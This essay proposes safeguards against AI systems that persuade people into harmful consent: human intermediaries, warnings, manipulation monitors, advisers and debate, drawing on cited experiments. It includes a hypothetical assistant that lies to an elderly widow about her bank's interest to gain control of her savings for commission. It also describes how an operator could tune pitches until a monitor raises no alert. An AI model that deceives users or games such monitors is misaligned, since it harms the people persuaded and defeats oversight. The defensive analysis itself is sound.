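On 16 March, after a second police visit had also failed, the police contacted the bank, which froze the account. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 and could not. The couple invented an urgent contract to try to get the block lifted, and did not accept that they were victims of fraud until the detective's third visit on 26 March. The bank's staff saved the £250,000 by refusing to send it, without having to be more convincing than the caller.

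### Six powers

An intermediary would need six powers to work the same way against an AI system. Donor assessors and guarantors' solicitors already have some of them.

- The intermediary sees the request but not the pitch. The asker states what it wants the person to agree to, and the intermediary stays out of the conversation that leads up to it. The arguments that convinced the person therefore do not reach the intermediary directly.
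- The request arrives on a short fixed form. The intermediary's scheme writes the questions, such as how much the person could lose, who profits and how to cancel, and the asker fills in names, amounts and dates. The intermediary then has a few facts to check instead of dozens of claims.
- The intermediary speaks to the person alone, with the AI system switched off or in another room. The person can then express doubts without the asker answering them immediately.
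- The intermediary can adjourn. Someone who feels uneasy but cannot say why then has time to find out, instead of having to object on the spot.
- The intermediary must refuse if the request fails to meet a condition set in advance. A superhuman persuader could probably produce a good argument for any exception, so the intermediary should not have the authority to make one. Doing nothing also stops the request, which protects people from intermediaries who are too timid to object.
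- The intermediary reports to a body that the asker does not fund or control. An intermediary who sees one request at a time cannot tell that the same system has made it to thousands of people, but the body can. It can also support an intermediary whom the asker is pressing to approve more requests.

The form has to limit what the asker can write, because making a message shorter does little to make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI system argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling the system to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive cut the length of its replies by about half, with no detectable loss of effect. A single tailored message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversation was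 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, which means the message still had about two-thirds of the effect. An asker with one free paragraph on the form could therefore still persuade a good many intermediaries.

### What an adjournment can achieve

An adjournment would be especially valuable if the persuader's effect wore off before the person had to decide, but the evidence suggests that this would take weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a political conversation remained after one month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 97 per cent would remain after a day and 80 per cent after a week. The effect probably fades faster at first, since a steady rate would leave almost nothing after ten months, when Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect an effect. The figure after a week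 may therefore be lower.

In two other studies, the effect of persuasion had not faded after two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then tried to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and two weeks later it was 7.0. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Only 47 people returned, and the chatbot had argued for strictness with only 26 of them.

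The other study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), had 400 participants. A reflective conversation with AI increased their intellectual humility, and the gain was the same size after 14 days. No one in either study was asked to agree to anything, and a reflective conversation is quite different from a sales pitch. But the studies are a good reason not to assume that people return to their earlier view after two weeks.

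A short adjournment would therefore help mainly by giving the intermediary time to check the form and see the person again, and by letting any deadline the asker has invented pass. The asker must also stop discussing the request during the adjournment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's influence in real life may depend on how often people talk to it, and an assistant that someone talks to every morning could renew its effect daily. The Philipps remained convinced for ten days after the bank froze their account, and the caller was still giving them instructions for at least some of that time.

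### Warning the person beforehand

An intermediary could also prepare the person before the asker makes its case. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short on-screen warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants who saw it read that AI models can sound confident, may have motives beyond accuracy, can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

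In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and about half of them, chosen at random, saw the warning first. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw the same general warning, others also learned which side the AI would argue for, and the rest saw no warning. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

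Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a confidence interval from 37 to 59 per cent. Revealing which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for intermediaries, who could give the general warning without knowing the AI's instructions or relying on its operator to disclose them.

The 48 per cent figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so this looks more like a quarter than a half. The two methods give different weights to the experiments and topics, which varied a lot in how much views changed without a warning. Some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, which a warning would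 not prevent, so the percentage reduction in persuasion itself could be larger than either estimate. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measured views only immediately after the conversation.

Other experiments have had mixed results. The table gives the shopping experiment's effect as the increase in sponsored choices compared with ordinary search.

| Experiment | Topic | What people learned beforehand | Reduction in the AI's effect |
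|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | US politics | AI can follow instructions to persuade, and may be selective | 48% on the main estimate |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | UK policies | The chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 50% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | The AI will try to change your mind | 16%, possibly chance |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Choosing a book | The chatbot will promote some books, which have labels | 15%, possibly chance |

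The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect a reduction only if it was more than half the effect. But Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97 per cent that half or more of the effect remained after the warning, so a reduction as large as the ones in politics seems unlikely. Perhaps warnings work less well when the AI has good evidence. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, its effect fell from 10.9 points to 3.8. People who expect persuasion may still sensibly accept a fact that shows they were wrong, whereas in politics the warning reminds them that there is another side.

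A request for someone's savings would probably involve both facts and one-sided advice, so it is hard to say which result applies. The shopping experiment is the only one of the four in which everyone made a real choice about something they could receive, and the warning made the least difference there. Telling people afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted also had little effect, lowering the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar by about 5 percentage points.

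None of these experiments tested whether a warning works better from a human than from a screen. The nearest evidence is a 2014 field experiment on telephone fraud by Scheibe and colleagues, cited in Burke, Kieffer and colleagues' *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (2021). Warnings by phone made past victims more resistant to scams. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* adds that the callers were elderly volunteers at a centre run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, and that the researchers tested the victims with a mock scam. The experiment shows that a stranger's spoken warning can help people who are easy to deceive, but not that speaking works better than writing.

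A human intermediary might help because people can ignore a warning on a screen. In *Mental States*, which reports interviews with scam victims, 53 per cent had encountered a warning while paying, and 35 per cent had skipped it. Some thought it was a general notice or a system fault, and 12 per cent asked the scammer about it. These percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the sample was probably tiny. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, a study of scam prevention, links a warning's success to careful thought about the message's content. An intermediary can encourage such thought by asking the person to explain the warning and say what a one-sided pitch might leave out.

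But the detective who visited the Philipps was hard to ignore, and her first two warnings still failed, probably because the caller had already won their trust. An intermediary should therefore warn people when they start using an assistant, and again before a serious request. Researchers could test whether a warning works better when a person gives it. They could give people no warning, an on-screen warning, or the same warning from an intermediary, then have an AI system ask them for something they would mind losing.

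### An assistant asks to manage someone's savings

Suppose Joan, an 81-year-old widow who seldom goes out, talks to an AI assistant every day. She has £80,000 in savings. The assistant asks for authority to move the money without checking with her each time. Her bank will not accept the authority until an intermediary from an independent scheme approves it.

Joan's isolation matters for two reasons. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, a study of fraud victims, suggests that loneliness makes people more receptive to messages that promise to relieve it. She also has nobody to ask for a second opinion, and *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites research in which people who had spotted a fraud themselves were more likely to say they always consult someone.

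The intermediary sees only the form, which the assistant's operator has filled in. The authority would cover all £80,000, allow payments to anyone and have no end date. Joan could cancel it with 30 days' notice. The operator would earn commission on investments the assistant chose. The question about commission is important because an intermediary who looked only for high-pressure tactics could miss a hidden incentive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which AI with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial choices, and a hidden incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

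The intermediary visits Joan at home and asks her to leave her phone and smart speaker in another room. The intermediary then asks:

- what she would be agreeing to, in her own words;
- what she hopes to get out of it;
- what the assistant said would happen if she refused;
- whether anyone has suggested what she should say today.

Joan says she worries about forgetting bills, and that the assistant told her the bank was about to stop paying interest. This gives the intermediary one claim to check that influenced her. The bank says it has no such plan. The intermediary also confirms the commission and the cancellation terms, and asks the bank whether a smaller authority would cover the bills.

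Under the scheme's rules, any such authority must have a spending limit and let the customer cancel immediately. The request has neither, so the intermediary has to refuse it, even if Joan is keen. The intermediary can approve a narrower version that lets the assistant pay up to £400 a month for six months. If the assistant were dishonest, the most Joan could lose before the next review would be £2,400, or 3 per cent of her savings. If she still wants the wider authority, the operator can submit a version that meets the conditions. The intermediary would then adjourn for two weeks before seeing Joan again, and the assistant must not mention the wider authority during that time. The intermediary also reports the false claim about interest, so that the scheme can find out whether other customers heard it.

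The process could fail at several points. The operator might lie on the form, or Joan might not mention what the assistant told her about interest. She might also repeat the intermediary's questions to the assistant that evening, which would let it prepare her for the second visit.

The most serious gap is that the assistant could bypass the intermediary: instead of asking for authority, it could persuade Joan to make the transfers herself, as the Philipps did. In their case, the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's instructions promptly, whether or not they are wise. The court added that a bank could agree by contract to refuse a payment if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had tricked the customer. Joan would need a similar term, or a new law, to cover large transfers she made herself.

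### If the person declines the meeting or rehearses the answers

An assistant that talks to Joan every day could persuade her that the intermediary is a busybody who thinks she is senile. If people in her position can cancel the meeting by ticking a box, the safeguard will mostly reach those who already had doubts.

The scheme could let Joan decline further help only after a private meeting, much as an inspector must ask a detainee who no longer wants a lawyer why they have changed their mind. Or she could decide when she first gets the assistant that any later request to skip the meeting will take effect only after a month. This is less paternalistic because she sets the restriction herself, but it doesn't help someone who has already relied on an assistant for years. A competent adult can reasonably find a compulsory meeting patronising, as one man in Jessiman and Cameron's focus groups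 found the offer of an appropriate adult. One compulsory meeting still seems justified when someone could lose most of their savings, but not when they are authorising a small payment they can easily reverse.

Even in a private meeting, Joan might give answers that the assistant had rehearsed with her. Dr Philipp falsely told a cashier that he had previously dealt with the company receiving the money. According to Retail Banker International's *Barclays need not repay a couple scammed out of 700k judge rules*, the couple also let the fraudster listen to their meetings at the bank through an open phone line. Removing Joan's devices would stop the assistant from listening in, but it wouldn't prevent rehearsal. Asking her to explain the arrangement in her own words helps only until the persuader starts rehearsing that explanation with her too.

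The conditions for approval should therefore depend as little as possible on what the person says. The bank can tell the intermediary whether Joan owns the account that would receive her money, and a £400 limit works whether or not she tells the truth. This protection is weaker when a decision depends on something hardly anyone else can check, such as whether she really wants to donate a kidney.

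### If the persuader influences the intermediary

An intermediary who reviews one assistant's requests for two years may come to trust its operator, especially if the early requests are harmless. The operator could also compare thousands of decisions and learn which answers get approval, without speaking to an intermediary. The scheme could assign cases at random, move intermediaries between operators, and have a second person review some approved requests without knowing the first decision.

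Controlling what happens outside work would be harder. Many intermediaries would presumably use AI assistants themselves, perhaps the same ones whose requests they review, and a ban on discussing cases would be difficult to enforce. Fixed conditions would limit the damage, because even an intermediary who trusted the operator completely could not approve an authority without a spending limit. But an operator would then have more reason to lobby the people who write the conditions, and those people could be just as easy to persuade.

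### If the intermediary misses a lie in the pitch

An intermediary who never hears the pitch may not discover that it contained a lie. This is a loss, but hearing the pitch might not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were poor at recognising false claims. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot openly steered people towards sponsored books, and only 22 per cent of those who had not been warned reported noticing any bias. A trained intermediary would probably notice more, but would also risk being convinced.

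Asking the person what mattered to them is a safer way to find some of the lies. Costello and colleagues found that participants' own explanations and an analysis of the AI's messages both linked larger changes in belief to facts and reasoning rather than rapport. So people may be able to say roughly what convinced them, though they could easily forget a detail or feel embarrassed to repeat it. The operator could also keep a recording and send it to the outside body if someone complained, and the intermediary would still not have to hear it before deciding.

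### If the rules block good requests

Fixed conditions will sometimes stop requests that would have helped the person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that the conditions stop 80 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the rest. They would stop 40 harmful requests and 95 good ones, so most of the people whose requests were stopped would have a legitimate complaint.

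Mistaken refusals may be acceptable when the decision is about savings. If each harmful request would have cost £20,000 and each mistaken refusal cost £50 in time and lost interest, the rules would prevent losses of £800,000 at a cost of £4,750. But a compulsory adjournment could do more harm than a persuasive recruiter to a patient who might benefit from a trial drug that doctors have to give within hours. A scheme for urgent trials would therefore need conditions that the intermediary can check immediately.

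## The case for software that watches or answers the persuader on the person's behalf

An intermediary who sees only a form avoids the persuader's arguments, but the person asked still has to face them alone. Supporters of protective software think that only another machine can keep up with the persuader then. A human cannot check 37 claims during a short conversation, and an assistant like Joan's could spread its case over several months. Software could read every message as it arrived, at any hour, and would cost much less than a human.

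Such software could take three forms:

- a monitor, which watches the conversation and warns the person when a message looks manipulative;
- a loyal adviser, which discusses the request with the person in private and recommends what would be best for them;
- an opposing advocate, which argues against the request so that the person hears both sides.

### A monitor that flags manipulation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 150 American adults in five groups of 30. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. It sent each of them 28 messages, and the researchers had told it to be manipulative in 10. In these it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic the user had not raised, or gave harmful advice. After each one, participants chose whether to follow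 the chatbot's suggestion.

A separate AI model read every exchange. In two of the groups, when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the participant to think again. One group could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups saw no alerts but read about the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Everyone could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

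| What participants received | Manipulative messages they flagged | Steered choices in which they followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts they had to answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain. In one choice, between two real hotels, half of the participants without help picked the hotel with the higher price and lower ratings, compared with 13 per cent of those who had these alerts.

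Participants flagged hardly any manipulation without help, and alerts did not make them flag more. Someone who has just seen an alert may see no point in flagging the manipulation too, but participants who had alerts did not report more manipulation afterwards either. Making them write a reply to the alerts did not seem to help, although the difference between the two alert groups could be due to chance. This is a reason to doubt that software should make people explain every warning, even if a human intermediary might usefully ask them to explain one.

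The monitor also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible alerts, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 planned manipulations and flagged 4.1 of the 18 other messages, so about a third of its alerts were false. Unplanned manipulation cannot explain many of these, because when the researchers checked a sample, each found manipulation in only 2 per cent of the messages meant to be neutral.

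False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer. If 10 of every 1,000 messages were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would correctly flag about 9 messages and wrongly flag about 224. Most people would soon ignore the alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, and that a faulty monitor can turn them away from accurate information. They measured compliance only for the steered choices, so that measure does not show whether the alerts also made people reject good suggestions.

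A monitor that looks for flattery and pressure could also miss a pitch that relies on the number of its claims. A system could talk someone into a bad loan using only true, relevant and one-sided facts, and the monitor might never raise an alert.

### Labels from the persuader's own plan

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when the manipulation did not have to be detected. They asked 488 American adults to get advice from an AI system instructed to steer them towards a hidden, harmful aim. For example, it might nudge someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. Before each reply, the system had to choose which manipulative tactic and hidden aim to use, if any.

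An interface called DISARM turned these plans into warnings for 238 of the participants. After the third reply, they all saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag then marked each manipulative reply. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the system's aim, and those with it moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less.

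A dishonest lender would not hand over its system's plan, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a monitor would achieve in practice. Smith and colleagues also tried having an AI model identify the tactics from the text alone. Its agreement with two human annotators was at most 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The researchers who checked the *AI Watchdog* messages agreed much more often, probably because its manipulations were cruder, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. A superhuman persuader would presumably be subtler.

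The detailed labels may not have been necessary. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the notice alone might have produced much of the effect, especially since simple warnings have worked in some other experiments.

Both experiments suggest that recognising manipulation is different from resisting it. Someone who tells a bank they knew they were hearing a sales pitch, for example, may still have been persuaded by it. The dismissible alerts in *AI Watchdog* changed people's choices without making them flag more manipulation. DISARM greatly lowered people's opinion of the AI system's ethics and intentions, but had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure several outcomes separately, including whether people recognise the manipulation, change their beliefs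 or behaviour, or leave.

DISARM's users seldom confronted the system about its motives. They disputed its arguments about six times as often, and in 40 per cent of their messages they continued the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. Critics of the appropriate adult have a similar worry about silent third parties. A person might take the monitor's silence to mean that everything is fine, and a lender might later use that silence as evidence that the person agreed freely.

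### An adviser on the person's side

An adviser could do more than a monitor. If a lender's system told a woman that guaranteeing her husband's loan was routine, the adviser could read the contract, tell her that she might lose the house, and suggest a limit on the guarantee. She could ask it questions without the lender or her husband listening.

The value of such software depends on whether its advice is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, participants could question an AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, but this average combines two large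 and opposite effects.

When participants started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 74.7 per cent of their final answers were right. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3 per cent were. The adviser could therefore mislead a person as much as the original persuader could.

These results also allow a rough estimate of how reliable an adviser needs to be. Participants whose first answer the adviser supported sometimes changed their minds too. When it supported a right answer, 89.6 per cent stayed right, and when it supported a wrong one, 18.9 per cent became right. If 61.4 per cent of people start with the right answer, their final accuracy would be:

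- with an adviser that is always right, 0.614 × 89.6 + 0.386 × 74.7 ≈ 84 per cent;
- with an adviser that is always wrong, 0.614 × 49.3 + 0.386 × 18.9 ≈ 38 per cent.

With an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would be right about 79 per cent of the time, but an adviser that was right only half the time would not help them. People would probably trust an adviser more if they believed it was on their side, which would increase both the benefit and the harm.

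It therefore matters who supplies the adviser. If the company asking for consent also provides the adviser, it has a reason to make the adviser honest about small matters but quiet about the expensive one. Appropriate adult schemes that depend on police funding have a similar conflict of interest, but a company could change the advice given to millions of people with one update. The company might not intend to bias the adviser. If it tracks completed purchases, it may keep whichever version of the adviser puts off the fewest customers.

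Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a monitor from a third party that does not share the chatbot company's incentives. They also want it to run on the user's device, because it has to read every message and its data could reveal which people are easiest to steer. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot and reported less manipulation, so a seller would pay well for a list of such people.

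### An advocate that argues the other side

An opposing advocate does not have to be loyal or right, because the person hears both the case for agreeing and the case for refusing before deciding. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement, which they call debate, as a way for humans to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Rahman and colleagues also held 448 sessions in which two AI systems argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. By the estimate above, a lone adviser would have to be correct about 70 per cent of the time to do as well. Debate therefore seems the better choice unless somebody can tell whether the adviser is honest and competent.

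Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model and less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one statement, accuracy was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

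The gain of 16 points is less impressive because the debate group began below 50 per cent, and guessing at random would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for those who were more confident, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Debate does not always help. Carro and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. They also describe later experiments in which debate did help, because the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

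That condition matters for consent. AI systems may well know more than a patient about a drug's side effects, or more than a guarantor about what happens when a borrower defaults. But they do not know better than a woman whether she wants to give her brother a kidney. A debate could help her understand the operation, but it would not make her any more comfortable disappointing her family by refusing.

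The two sides also have to be evenly matched. Both experiments used the same model for each side, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words. A lender could afford a more powerful system than the one on a customer's phone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments in which debate was the best of several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved. Without a limit on length, an advocate that answered 37 claims with 37 of its own would also double what the person has to read.

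An advocate that opposes every request will sometimes argue against a good one. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, between 12 and 20 per cent of people who had started with the right answer ended with the wrong one, depending on how confident they had been. That risk may be acceptable when someone is about to hand over their savings, but it is harder to justify for a patient who has sensibly decided to join a trial.

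Letting another AI system judge the debate would spare people the extra reading, but this looks less promising. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the other AI judges showed no clear gain.

### When two models make the same mistake

Software protects people less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the persuader. A second copy of the persuader's model is therefore better at detecting deliberate lies than unintended errors. It may catch a lie because it has no instruction to repeat it, but if both copies have learned the same false statement about a drug, the second will probably confirm it.

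Carro and colleagues also studied panels of AI judges and gave some judges false beliefs. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be chance. When the panel included different models with different assigned personalities, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Among identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. This supports using an adviser from a different developer, although the personalities might have caused some of the improvement. The experiment also does not show how often different companies' models make the same mistakes on their own, because the researchers planted the false beliefs.

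A widely used protective model would also be easy to practise against. The asker's company could test thousands of versions of a pitch on it and keep the ones that caused no alert. Carro and colleagues cite research in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's errors. Keeping the protective model secret would make such practice harder, but outsiders would also find it harder to check the model.

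### Software that checks and a human who can stop the request

A combined design would let software deal with the volume of claims and leave the power to stop the request with a human. It could work like this:

1. While the asker talks to the person, the software records each factual claim and compares it with the contract or another independent source.
2. It sends the intermediary a list showing each claim, the source, and whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it. The software cannot add arguments of its own.
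3. If a source contradicts a claim about what the person could lose or how they can cancel, the request goes on hold automatically.
4. The intermediary checks the contradicted claims, sees the person alone, and refuses the request if it fails the scheme's fixed conditions. The software cannot approve anything.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of 37 claims are false, and that the software catches 3 of them and wrongly flags 3 true ones. If each check takes two minutes, the intermediary could check the six flagged claims in 12 minutes, instead of all 37 in 74 minutes. In Joan's case, the software would have caught the claim about her bank's interest when the assistant made it, so the intermediary would not have had to rely on her memory.

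This arrangement also makes false alarms less harmful. Somebody in the middle of a conversation soon learns to ignore software that flags everything, but an intermediary can spend two minutes looking up a claim and then discard the alert. The intermediary should read the source rather than the software's explanation of it, because Si and colleagues found that people trust such explanations too readily. Discussing the case with the software may not help much either. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, accuracy rose only from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

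Some protections, such as Joan's £400 limit, need neither AI nor a human once they are in place. The human is most useful for questions no document can settle, such as whether Joan wants the arrangement and whether she fears what will happen if she refuses.

The software would still miss false claims that no source contradicts, as well as anything the asker left out. It can also monitor only the conversations it has access to. An assistant could make its most misleading claims through a smart speaker while the software monitored the chat on Joan's phone.

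Somebody also has to check the software, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues regard independent audits as a basic requirement. The outside body that receives intermediaries' reports could do this by running test conversations containing lies it had written. The auditors would not need to be cleverer than the persuader or the monitor, because they would already know where the lies were. They should repeat the tests while the software is in use, because a monitor's performance can drop after it is selected. The *AI Watchdog* monitor matched the researchers' script 92 per cent of the time when the researchers selected it, but about 80 per cent during the experiment.

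### Whether it would work for vulnerable people

*AI Watchdog*, DISARM and the two debate experiments recruited adults online, and none selected them for the kinds of vulnerability that Code C describes. More than half of DISARM's participants used AI daily or almost daily, and on average they rated their understanding of it fairly highly. None of the four experiments gave a human the power to stop a request, and no participant stood to lose savings or undergo surgery. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention design workshops in which 17 older adults explored how conversational software might help them deal with misinformation, but these workshops did not test whether such software protects people.

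There are reasons to expect different results with vulnerable people. Repeated interruptions may have confused people with schizophrenia in the Florida consent experiment, and the *AI Watchdog* monitor interrupted about 13 times in 28 messages. Someone who readily agrees with whatever they hear might agree with whichever of the adviser and the asker spoke last. An opposing advocate could leave a frightened person more confused. The combined design sends the alerts to the intermediary, so the person has less to deal with. It therefore seems the most suitable of these designs to try first with vulnerable people.

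A trial could randomly assign people to face a request alone, with the software, with an intermediary who can stop the request, or with both. Some requests should be good for the person and others bad, and each should involve a small amount of real money that the researchers refund afterwards. The trial should include people with learning disabilities and people who have already lost money to fraud. The researchers should count the good requests each arrangement blocks and the bad ones it lets through.
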